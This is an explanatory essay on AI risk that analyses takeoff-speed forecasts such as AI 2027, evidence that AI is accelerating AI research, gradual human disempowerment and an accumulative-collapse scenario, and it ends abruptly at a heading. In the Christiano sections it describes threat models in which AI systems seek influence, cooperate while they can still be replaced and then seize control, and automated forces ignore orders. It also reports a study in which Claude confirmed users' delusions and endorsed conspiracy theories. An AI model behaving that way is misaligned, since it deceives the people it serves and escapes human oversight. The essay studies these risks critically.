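The AI 2027 scenario requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner. AI that helps with research is not enough to guarantee this, because it also depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research. If the company makes them twice as efficient, it can run twice as many on the same chips, and research goes twice as fast. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and a workforce twice the size does it. So

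time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps growing. In the two invented examples below, the first doubling takes a year.

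| Doubling of efficiency | Accelerating, r = 2 | Fading, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| **Total for a 16-fold gain** | **about 2.6 years** | **15 years** |

In the accelerating case, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into about 41 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall as the technology approaches physical limits or good ideas run out. A takeoff depends on how far AI gets before r drops below 1. A company could go through eight quick doublings, a 256-fold gain, before progress slows, and its AI might already be a superintelligence by then. The fading case still carries risk, since its 16-fold gain in fifteen years comes on top of whatever better chips and human researchers add.

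### Computing power, experiments and hardware

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In practice they have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. If doubling the workforce made research only 41% faster, progress in the accelerating example would stop speeding up. Each doubling of efficiency would need 41% more research than the last, and the larger workforce would do research 41% faster, so every doubling would take twelve months. A company could still speed up by also buying more chips, but it would depend on its suppliers.

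Parts of the job that AI cannot do have a similar effect. Suppose programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it 20 times as fast. In a project that used to take 100 days, the programming now takes 2.5 days instead of 50, but the other work still takes 50. The project therefore takes 52.5 days, so the team works only about 1.9 times as fast.

A better training method also has no effect until a company has trained a model with it. When the AI Futures Project added this step to its forecasting model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely. The forecasting model leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up the design and production of chips. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks that including this would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. To allow for delays that nobody has thought of, he also gives a 25% chance that something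 prevents a takeoff of less than six months.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and other key components were limiting how fast the industry could grow. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that these shortages and a decline in open research might act as natural guardrails. They would help if people used the extra time, but a shortage ends when suppliers build more factories, whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

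Very powerful AI may not require a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 adjustable quantities, so a researcher at METR, the evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, built one with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research, if computing power and efficiency keep growing at current rates. In most of the model's simulations, AI becomes at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035. This happens without the two things that produce the fastest takeoffs in the larger model, full automation of coding and superhuman judgement about which experiments to run. The simpler model is easier to understand, but it still extends current trends for years into conditions that nobody has observed.

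### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the pace in the story. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents changed how programmers worked.

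Some of AI 2027's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain led its American rivals by three to nine months, while the real leader was at most two months ahead.

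They also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Measured by the length of coding task that AI could complete, progress was 66% as fast as in the original graph and 104% as fast as in a corrected version. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead.

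If AI progresses at 65% of the forecast pace, the takeoff starts later and lasts longer. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the takeoff starts in late 2027 and lasts about 18 months instead of 12. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

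By then they already expected slower progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before it could do all of the coding. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) began to reverse this shift, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

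Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used three methods to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. These were based on the length of coding tasks AI could manage, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI sped up those companies' programmers. They prefer the third. In a simple version of it, Kokotajlo assumed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the date would be November 2027.

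All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people chose the assumptions for each method. They acknowledged that they might have leaned towards confirming their existing beliefs, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing the assumptions.

In the same August post, the forecasters estimated that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. They saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's leading AI projects and given priority to acquiring computing power, as it does in the story in mid-2026. Their prediction that Chinese models would lag six months behind was close to the actual gap of roughly seven. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal insiders by then, but they doubted that Anthropic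 or OpenAI met that standard, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents.

Other forecasters also erred in both directions. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, covers a survey of forecasts for the year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than AI 2027 had supposed. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario had placed in June.

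AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, with real progress running at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace by its authors' own estimates. This is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but revenue and test scores could have risen quickly whether r was above or below 1. How much AI is speeding up its own development is more relevant evidence about a takeoff.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

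Early evidence on whether AI speeds up programmers was mixed. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought that figure was too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Anthropic's employees estimated an average fourfold speed-up in the company's April 2026 survey, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and coding is only part of the employees' research.

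For METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, reviewers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says they tracked the models' combined score from many tests. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

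Scores could rise faster for many reasons, such as more hiring, better data or larger training runs. METR concluded that changes in training compute could not explain the faster rise, but the public version of the study leaves out the specific evidence. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI, and it stressed how uncertain this was. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

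This guess changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a speed-up of 1.7 times would put Anthropic five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, and no other member of the group expected one sooner. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. By November, all the authors thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

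The new forecast relies heavily on one estimate from one company. The tests mostly had clear goals and answers that were easy to check. AI improves fastest on such tasks, so progress on vaguer research problems may have sped up less. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast and the speedup stayed at that level, ten years of progress would take about six years. A takeoff requires the speedup to keep growing, and one change of pace in October 2025 is little evidence of whether it will.

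Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, meaning that the whole process, from first idea to finished model, had not become significantly faster. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Both findings could be right, since two companies may use AI differently and measure progress differently. AI can write most of a company's code without making the whole research process much faster, as with the team that still had 50 days of other work. But Google's report is harder to reconcile with what its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published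 on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug the next models. This includes a lot of ordinary assistance, whose effect might matter to the people doing the work and still be too small to show up in a company-wide trend. The October report is better evidence about whether there was an overall speed-up, because it looked for one, although Google was assessing itself and the situation may have changed since.

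### Disagreement about dates and disagreement about speed

When superintelligence will arrive and how fast the takeoff will be are separate questions, and the members of the AI Futures Project disagreed on both in February 2026. All the dates and durations in the table come from their grading of the 2025 predictions.

| Forecast | AI automates all coding | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
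| AI 2027, as written | Early 2027 | Under a year |
| AI 2027 at its 2025 pace, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff | Mid-2028 | About 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2029 | About 1 year |
| Lifland's median | Early 2030s | About 2 years |

Kokotajlo's forecast and the adjusted version of the story both put superintelligence in roughly 2030, but they differ on when coding would be fully automated. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, governments would have more time to prepare before that happened but only about a year to respond afterwards. In the adjusted story, it would happen sooner, and governments would have about two years to respond. A government that needs eighteen months to pass a law could therefore wait until coding was fully automated in the adjusted story, but would have to start earlier under Kokotajlo's forecast.

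In the autumn of 2026, several well-known observers began to expect advanced AI sooner. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covered the same revisions for defence readers, under the headline that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

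Opinion has moved quickly before. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and thought making them work would take a decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt "this much behind as a programmer". Many of these people read the same reports and listen to one another, so five revisions in one month are not independent evidence.

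METR's eight-quantity model predicts that AI research will be almost fully automated in late 2032, about five years after the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher. But the model dates from February 2026, so it doesn't account for METR's later findings about Anthropic.

Dates can also differ because forecasters have different events in mind. AI could outdo every AI researcher long before it could replace a good judge, therapist or diplomat. If one person expects the first in 2027 and another expects the second in 2047, anyone who accepts both dates must expect a twenty-year gap, which is a claim about takeoff speed. Such a gap is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's median of about a year from automated coding to superintelligence. It would not surprise someone who expects shortages of chips, experiments and real-world data to slow AI research.

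The same disagreement came up at a workshop in July 2025. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in AI companies as a sign that full automation of research is coming, perhaps followed by a rapid acceleration that people could not understand or control. Others see it as one more software tool. Both groups can cite a company where AI writes most of the code as support for their view. Their predictions should diverge once AI does nearly all of the research, because only the first group would expect the doublings to get shorter. But by then there might be only months left to act.

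Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if developers went as fast as the technology allows. If governments or companies deliberately slow development and superintelligence does not appear in 2027 or 2028, that would not show that the danger was imaginary.

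## Gradual disempowerment

In gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and individuals hand one decision after another to AI because it decides better or more cheaply, until people have little influence over their own future. This could be an existential catastrophe even without a fast takeoff and without AI attacking anyone. The process would be gradual only compared with a takeover in days or months, and some people who take it seriously think it could be complete within five to ten years.

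### Bad measures and sudden breakdowns

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described an early version of the idea. Christiano thought that an AI catastrophe would probably start with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, rather than with a malicious system taking its creators by surprise. An AI system can learn to win votes for a candidate by trying thousands of messages and keeping the ones that work, but it cannot use this method to learn to help a voter decide whether the candidate deserves to win, because no quick result shows whether it has succeeded.

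Suppose a city uses AI to reduce reported burglaries. At first the system sends patrols to the right streets, and both burglaries and reports fall. Once better patrols can't reduce burglaries much further, the easiest way to improve the figures may be to make burglaries harder to report. Christiano expected police forces to create a false sense of security, companies to profit by manipulating customers, and legislators to pass laws that only seem to help.

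People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures, which Christiano thought would work for a while. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to correct them and would have to judge that AI by measurable results too. Many people would be getting richer, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

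Christiano's story can also end abruptly, if the hidden aims that worry Yudkowsky and Soares arise in thousands of systems throughout the economy. Systems seeking influence would do well in training and cooperate as long as people could replace them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause a few of them to fail. The disruption would expose others to conditions they had never encountered in training, causing more failures. Systems that had cooperated to gain influence would now do better by seizing it for themselves.

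Whether a society could survive failures in its automated systems depends on how likely those systems are to fail together. Suppose a country relies on five such systems and can recover if two fail, but not if three do. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing at least three is about 1 in 100,000. If all five also share a flaw that has a 0.5% chance of disabling them together that year, the chance is at least 1 in 200.

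The breakdown might take only days, after years of growing dependence on automated systems. People would pass the point of no return when they could no longer manage without those systems, perhaps long before any of them failed. There might be little warning, because organisations that are good at fixing small failures may never have the medium-sized one that would alarm everybody. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path also ends with a trigger, but only after earlier harms have visibly weakened society. In Christiano's account, society could look prosperous until the day it broke down. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

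The gradual loss of control could happen even if no AI system sought influence for itself. The sudden catastrophe requires systems that do, and Christiano did not know how often training would produce them. Developers who improve their systems in small steps might notice this tendency while the systems are still bad at acting on it.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. Economies and governments broadly serve people's interests today, partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot work without people. Companies need staff, armies need soldiers and governments need taxpayers, so they all have to keep people alive, reasonably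 healthy and willing to cooperate. This second reason is easy to underrate because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI can undercut one that does not. Workers lose income and the ability to strike, resign or refuse to do something they think is wrong. People could be disempowered in this way even while living standards rise. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. Some years later it produces 240 and pays 72. Wages have gone up by a fifth, but workers' share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 30%, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. If the share kept falling, the owners of AI systems, or the systems themselves, could outbid ordinary people for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could lead to human extinction this way,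 because people need a lot of resources to live well and might eventually be unable to secure even the basics.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on its citizens' labour. The invented figures below illustrate how its incentives would change.

| | Taxes mostly on work | Taxes mostly on AI profits |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from citizens' work | 80 | 10 |
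| Revenue from AI profits | 20 | 190 |
| Share of revenue lost if a quarter of workers stop working | 20% | 1.25% |
| Extra revenue if better schools raise taxes on work by a fifth | 16 | 2 |

The second government is twice as rich and could easily afford better schools. But schools costing 10 units would bring in 16 for the first government and only 2 for the second, which would have to build them out of goodwill or because voters insisted. A general strike would hardly affect the second government's budget. But if a single AI company paid 60 of the 190 units, it could threaten to leave and take about 30% of the government's revenue with it.

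Countries that live on oil revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss as "rentier states", are the nearest existing comparison. Many give their citizens little say in government. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But Norway's government still needs people to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, and a fully automated state would not need them for those jobs.

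In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the argument but doubts that taxes are so important. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or withhold their work. Even dictators have had to keep their populations able to produce and fight. Automated police and soldiers would remove that limit, whether or not a small group was deliberately trying to seize power.

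Officials could also lose influence within the state. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions might cut human deliberation because it looks like an expensive delay once AI systems allocate resources at machine speed. Each cut could be sensible by itself. Removing an official who approves 99.9% of an AI's recommendations after a day's delay would be an obvious saving, even if the remaining 0.1% were the cases in which human judgement mattered most.

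Culture has also depended on people, who have written the songs, news and sermons and decided which to pass on. AI can now make all of these and provide companionship. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, gives the example of media companies that use AI to make increasingly addictive content. This entertainment could become a means of persuasion that affects elections. People might then come to want things that suit the media companies, including a larger role for AI.

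Losses of human influence over the economy, the state and culture would make one another harder to reverse. Workers who lost their jobs could ask the government for protection, but by then it might depend on taxes from the companies that had replaced them with AI. Those companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Redistribution would replace the lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it shifts the burden onto the state. People who no longer had an employer or a union would have to rely on their votes, while the government needed them less.

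All of this assumes that AI becomes good enough to replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for a third of their work, those people could still strike, and the government would still want them educated. Vredenburgh's point that existing AI can make society more fragile would still apply, but that is a different danger from institutions no longer needing people.

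### A point of no return that nobody sees

Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who estimated that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away because robots are difficult to build, but that an irrecoverable loss of control was only one to five years away. Mowshowitz found this plausible and thought it possible that the point of no return had already passed, since anyone could download powerful AI models. These are personal guesses from early 2025, not based on a forecasting model.

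In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how delegating work to AI could become irreversible at some point as the number of AI workers grows. In his example, people have handed their work to 100 billion AI workers. No one else is left to do it, and the AI workers together are powerful enough to stop people from taking it back. Nearly everyone doing anything in the world, as Christiano put it, would then be against reversing the change.

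Kulveit and colleagues do not know where that threshold lies, and they call for research to find it. There may be several. For example, a government might be able to replace its AI advisers as long as it employs people who understand the advisers' work, but the last of those people might retire a decade before anyone wants to make the change.

Several things would make the loss of control hard to notice. The earliest users of AI would gain from it, so handing over control would look like success. 80,000 Hours describes a company board that overrules its AI's strategy and sees the share price collapse because the AI was right. The board keeps its legal authority but learns not to use it. Elections and shareholder meetings would continue, and most of the time people would get what they asked for. Only a serious conflict between what people wanted and what the AI systems were doing would show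 who was in control, and it might not arise until people had already lost control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had given up their authority.

Tests could show earlier whether people still have control. A government could run a tax office without its AI system for a week each year, or have officials reverse a sample of automated decisions and check whether the reversals took effect. Success would show only that people could take back control of one office for a week, but it would be better evidence of human control than an organisation chart with a person at the top.

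### Evidence from conversations with Claude

AI assistants already influence what people believe and do, and Anthropic has tried to measure how often this goes wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the study's four authors, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

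The researchers counted people as disempowered to the extent that they held false beliefs, made value judgements that were not really their own, or acted against their own values. A single conversation rarely shows whether any of this has happened, so the researchers mostly measured whether the conversation could easily have led to it. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

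| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | A user relies on Claude for all moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | A user leaves many decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates in the severe column come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column also includes conversations rated "moderate", so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, one saying "it wasn't me". The real rates could be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

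Even rare problems affect many people when an assistant is popular. Sharma and colleagues estimate that out of 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. They also found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software.

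The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, even within the riskiest topics. They could not tell why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving ratings.

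Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Approval is the kind of measurable goal Christiano worries about, and a company that trained its assistant to maximise it could make disempowerment worse.

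Sharma and colleagues tested how far this applied to the method used to train Claude. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a standard preference model, which predicts what people would prefer, pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so it did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

None of this measures political power. Someone who lets Claude write every message to their partner could still have a job, savings and a vote that counts, while someone who never uses AI could lose all three to automation. Sharma and colleagues say that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* is more permanent and structural than anything they measured. But they suggest that the two could be linked, because people working with AI will probably outcompete people working alone before AI can work without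 them. If these teams produce work that departs from their human members' values, the economy and culture could start to drift from those values at that stage. The study did not test whether this is happening.

### Evidence from the labour market

Unemployment in the United States fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). We might expect it to have risen if AI were already making workers unnecessary. Other figures in the report were weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000, and hourly pay grew by 3.0% over the year, which was less than inflation and the slowest rate since May 2021.

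Unemployment fell partly because people left the workforce. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the workforce shrank by a million in a year, and that analysts' reactions ranged from celebration to alarm. One economist called the figures "awesomely strong", reasoning that employers had run out of people to hire. Another attributed the slow job growth to an ageing population and lower immigration. AI also creates some jobs, since investment in it has helped manufacturing. The headline figures don't show how much each of these effects contributed, and they are not evidence that employers in general have stopped needing people.

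People could keep their political power despite mass unemployment. About a quarter of American workers were out of work in 1933, and their votes helped to bring about the New Deal. People could also lose political power while nearly all of them had jobs, if those jobs consisted of carrying out decisions made by AI. Workers' share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from their work would be better indicators than the unemployment rate of whether institutions still needed them. To measure political influence directly, researchers would have to test whether government policy still changed when public opinion did.

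### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Well-aligned AI might warn people of the danger or help them avoid it, and Mowshowitz thinks this could work. Asking an AI to solve the alignment problem is risky because nobody yet knows whether to trust it, but gradual disempowerment is a problem for a world that has already solved alignment. People in that world could ask a trustworthy AI, more capable than themselves, what to do.

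By then, however, they might have taken irreversible steps, such as releasing powerful models to everyone. It also matters whom the AI is aligned with. A company's AI might truthfully report that replacing the staff would weaken workers' political influence, but if it added that a competitor will replace its own staff next month anyway, the company would have a strong reason to ignore the warning.

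Helping one person can also disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied this in simple simulated grids containing a user, an AI assistant and a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and serve the user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the grids, compared with 27% when it tried to give the user as many options as possible. The experiment shows that an assistant can harm third parties without disobeying anyone, and that the amount of harm depends heavily on what its developers ask it to do, although a grid with one bystander is much simpler than an economy with laws and courts.

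Alignment would still help a great deal. It would rule out the hidden influence-seekers in Christiano's abrupt ending. Honest AI could also make it easier to negotiate agreements and check that others were keeping them, though alignment could not make competitors want such agreements.

### Would people stop once they noticed?

People have often accepted economic costs to protect something they valued, for example by banning child labour and limiting pollution. If voters saw jobs and political influence disappearing, they would have a strong reason to demand limits on AI.

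Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who resisted would fall behind those who did not. Suppose two rival countries start with economies of equal size. One keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 2% a year, while the other hands those decisions to AI and grows by 5%. After ten years, the second country's economy is a third larger and can support a larger army. The first country might reasonably decide that it could not keep resisting alone. An agreement between the two would remove this pressure, but Mowshowitz expects restricting the use of AI everywhere to be harder than stopping a few companies from developing it, because millions of organisations would each have a reason to cheat.

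The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that AI systems would be unlikely to collude against humanity. He argued that American and Chinese systems would have little reason to work together, and that competition among many systems would provide checks and balances, as it does among people now. Mowshowitz replied that the scenario involves no collusion, and that competition between AI systems would limit each system's power without protecting people, just as checks and balances between human governments do not protect monkeys.

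The comparison with monkeys is too strong for the early stages, when people still own the companies, write the laws and do much of the work. People would be most able to coordinate then, even though they would have the least evidence of a problem. Whether they acted in time would depend on whether the warning signs grew faster than their influence shrank. Child labour laws offer only limited encouragement, because the reformers who won them lived in countries that depended on human workers.

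### Would ownership and voting be enough?

Cowen also expected people to keep owning AI systems, with ownership widely spread. People without jobs could then live on dividends and tell the AI what to do. Mowshowitz replied that owners would have to give up control to compete. An AI that must wait for its owner's approval is slower than one that may act alone, so cautious owners lose money to careless ones. Christiano imagined investors who own increasingly profitable companies and whose advisers manipulate them into believing that they are using their wealth to change the world.

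In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new source of wealth it brought. He also noted that English kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Kulveit and colleagues likewise cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital would not prevent disempowerment.

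History suggests that people can sometimes lose power without losing their wealth. Many English aristocrats stayed rich for generations after they lost their political dominance, and few of their descendants would call the outcome a catastrophe. Millions of people today own shares in companies they do not understand, and the law protects their dividends. But that protection depends on a state willing to enforce it against whoever controls the most productive assets, and it would not help people who owned no shares.

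Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, and politicians in most democracies take great care not to offend them. This counts against the idea that governments serve only those whose labour they need. However, pensioners also have allies among workers, on whom the state does depend, because workers have older relatives and most expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, pensioners and everyone else would have no allies whose labour the state needed.

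Duvenaud expects that people whose only income came from the state would become "full-time activists", because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more. They might also have to compete with AI for sympathy. The resources that keep one person alive could run perhaps millions of simulated beings who seemed more deserving, and some people would come to see spending those resources on a human as irresponsible. This last step is speculative, but voters could lose their claim on resources this way, because people were persuaded that simulated beings deserved them more, even if the voting system stayed intact.

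Some people accept that control might pass to AI but deny that this would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours allows that people could flourish in a society run by benevolent AI, or might one day choose to leave the future to worthy successors. By Greaves's definition, the handover would be an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed most of the future's expected value. An unplanned handover is less likely to go well than a chosen one, because competition would favor the AI systems that gained the most resources, whether or not they benefited people. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely any of these scenarios is.

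### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments first track how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and politics. Governments could then limit AI's influence by taxing the revenue it generates and sharing the proceeds, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and restricting AI's ownership of assets. Social norms in favour of human control could support these rules.

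They also want to give people more influence through faster, more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for their users' interests as capably as any corporate system. For example, a tenant whose landlord uses AI to write contracts could have an equally good AI to read them. Better forecasting tools would help people see where events were heading while they could still change course.

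Mowshowitz supports trying most of this but doubts that it would be enough. Companies could disguise AI income as human income, or pay people to act as the legal owners of assets that an AI controls. Human overseers would be little use if they could not understand the decisions they were reviewing and knew their employers would replace them for causing delays. Any country with strict rules would also face pressure from countries without them.

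Redistribution would also make people more dependent on the state, though how serious a problem this is depends partly on the form redistribution takes. A monthly payment lasts only as long as the government chooses to make it, while shares or land in people's own names would be harder to take back. Either would be easier to win while workers can still strike for it.

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that there is no convincing picture of how people could keep meaningful influence while highly capable AI ran much of society. They call for a new field of research, "ecosystem alignment", to study how whole societies of people and AI systems could stay in line with human values. Such research could take decades, but if Davidad's estimate is right, people have only a few years to use the results.

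## Accumulated damage that ends in collapse

On the accumulative path, smaller harms from many AI systems leave society too weak to survive a shock, and it stops working. By contrast, a society in which people had gradually lost their influence might still run smoothly. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

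### The perfect storm

By 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and each successful manipulation makes people easier to manipulate. Criminals hijack millions of household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether an official document or a message from a friend is genuine.

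Democracies as well as authoritarian states watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves because someone might be listening. AI profiling subjects some people to unfair scrutiny. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs, with separate technology and competing digital currencies.

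Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

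The year 2040 is part of the story, not a forecast. Companies begin the rapid, unmanaged deployment of AI in the late 2020s, so the damage builds for more than a decade before the attack. Some of this damage has already begun. Kasirzadeh cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of spyware against civil society in Poland.

### How small failures combine

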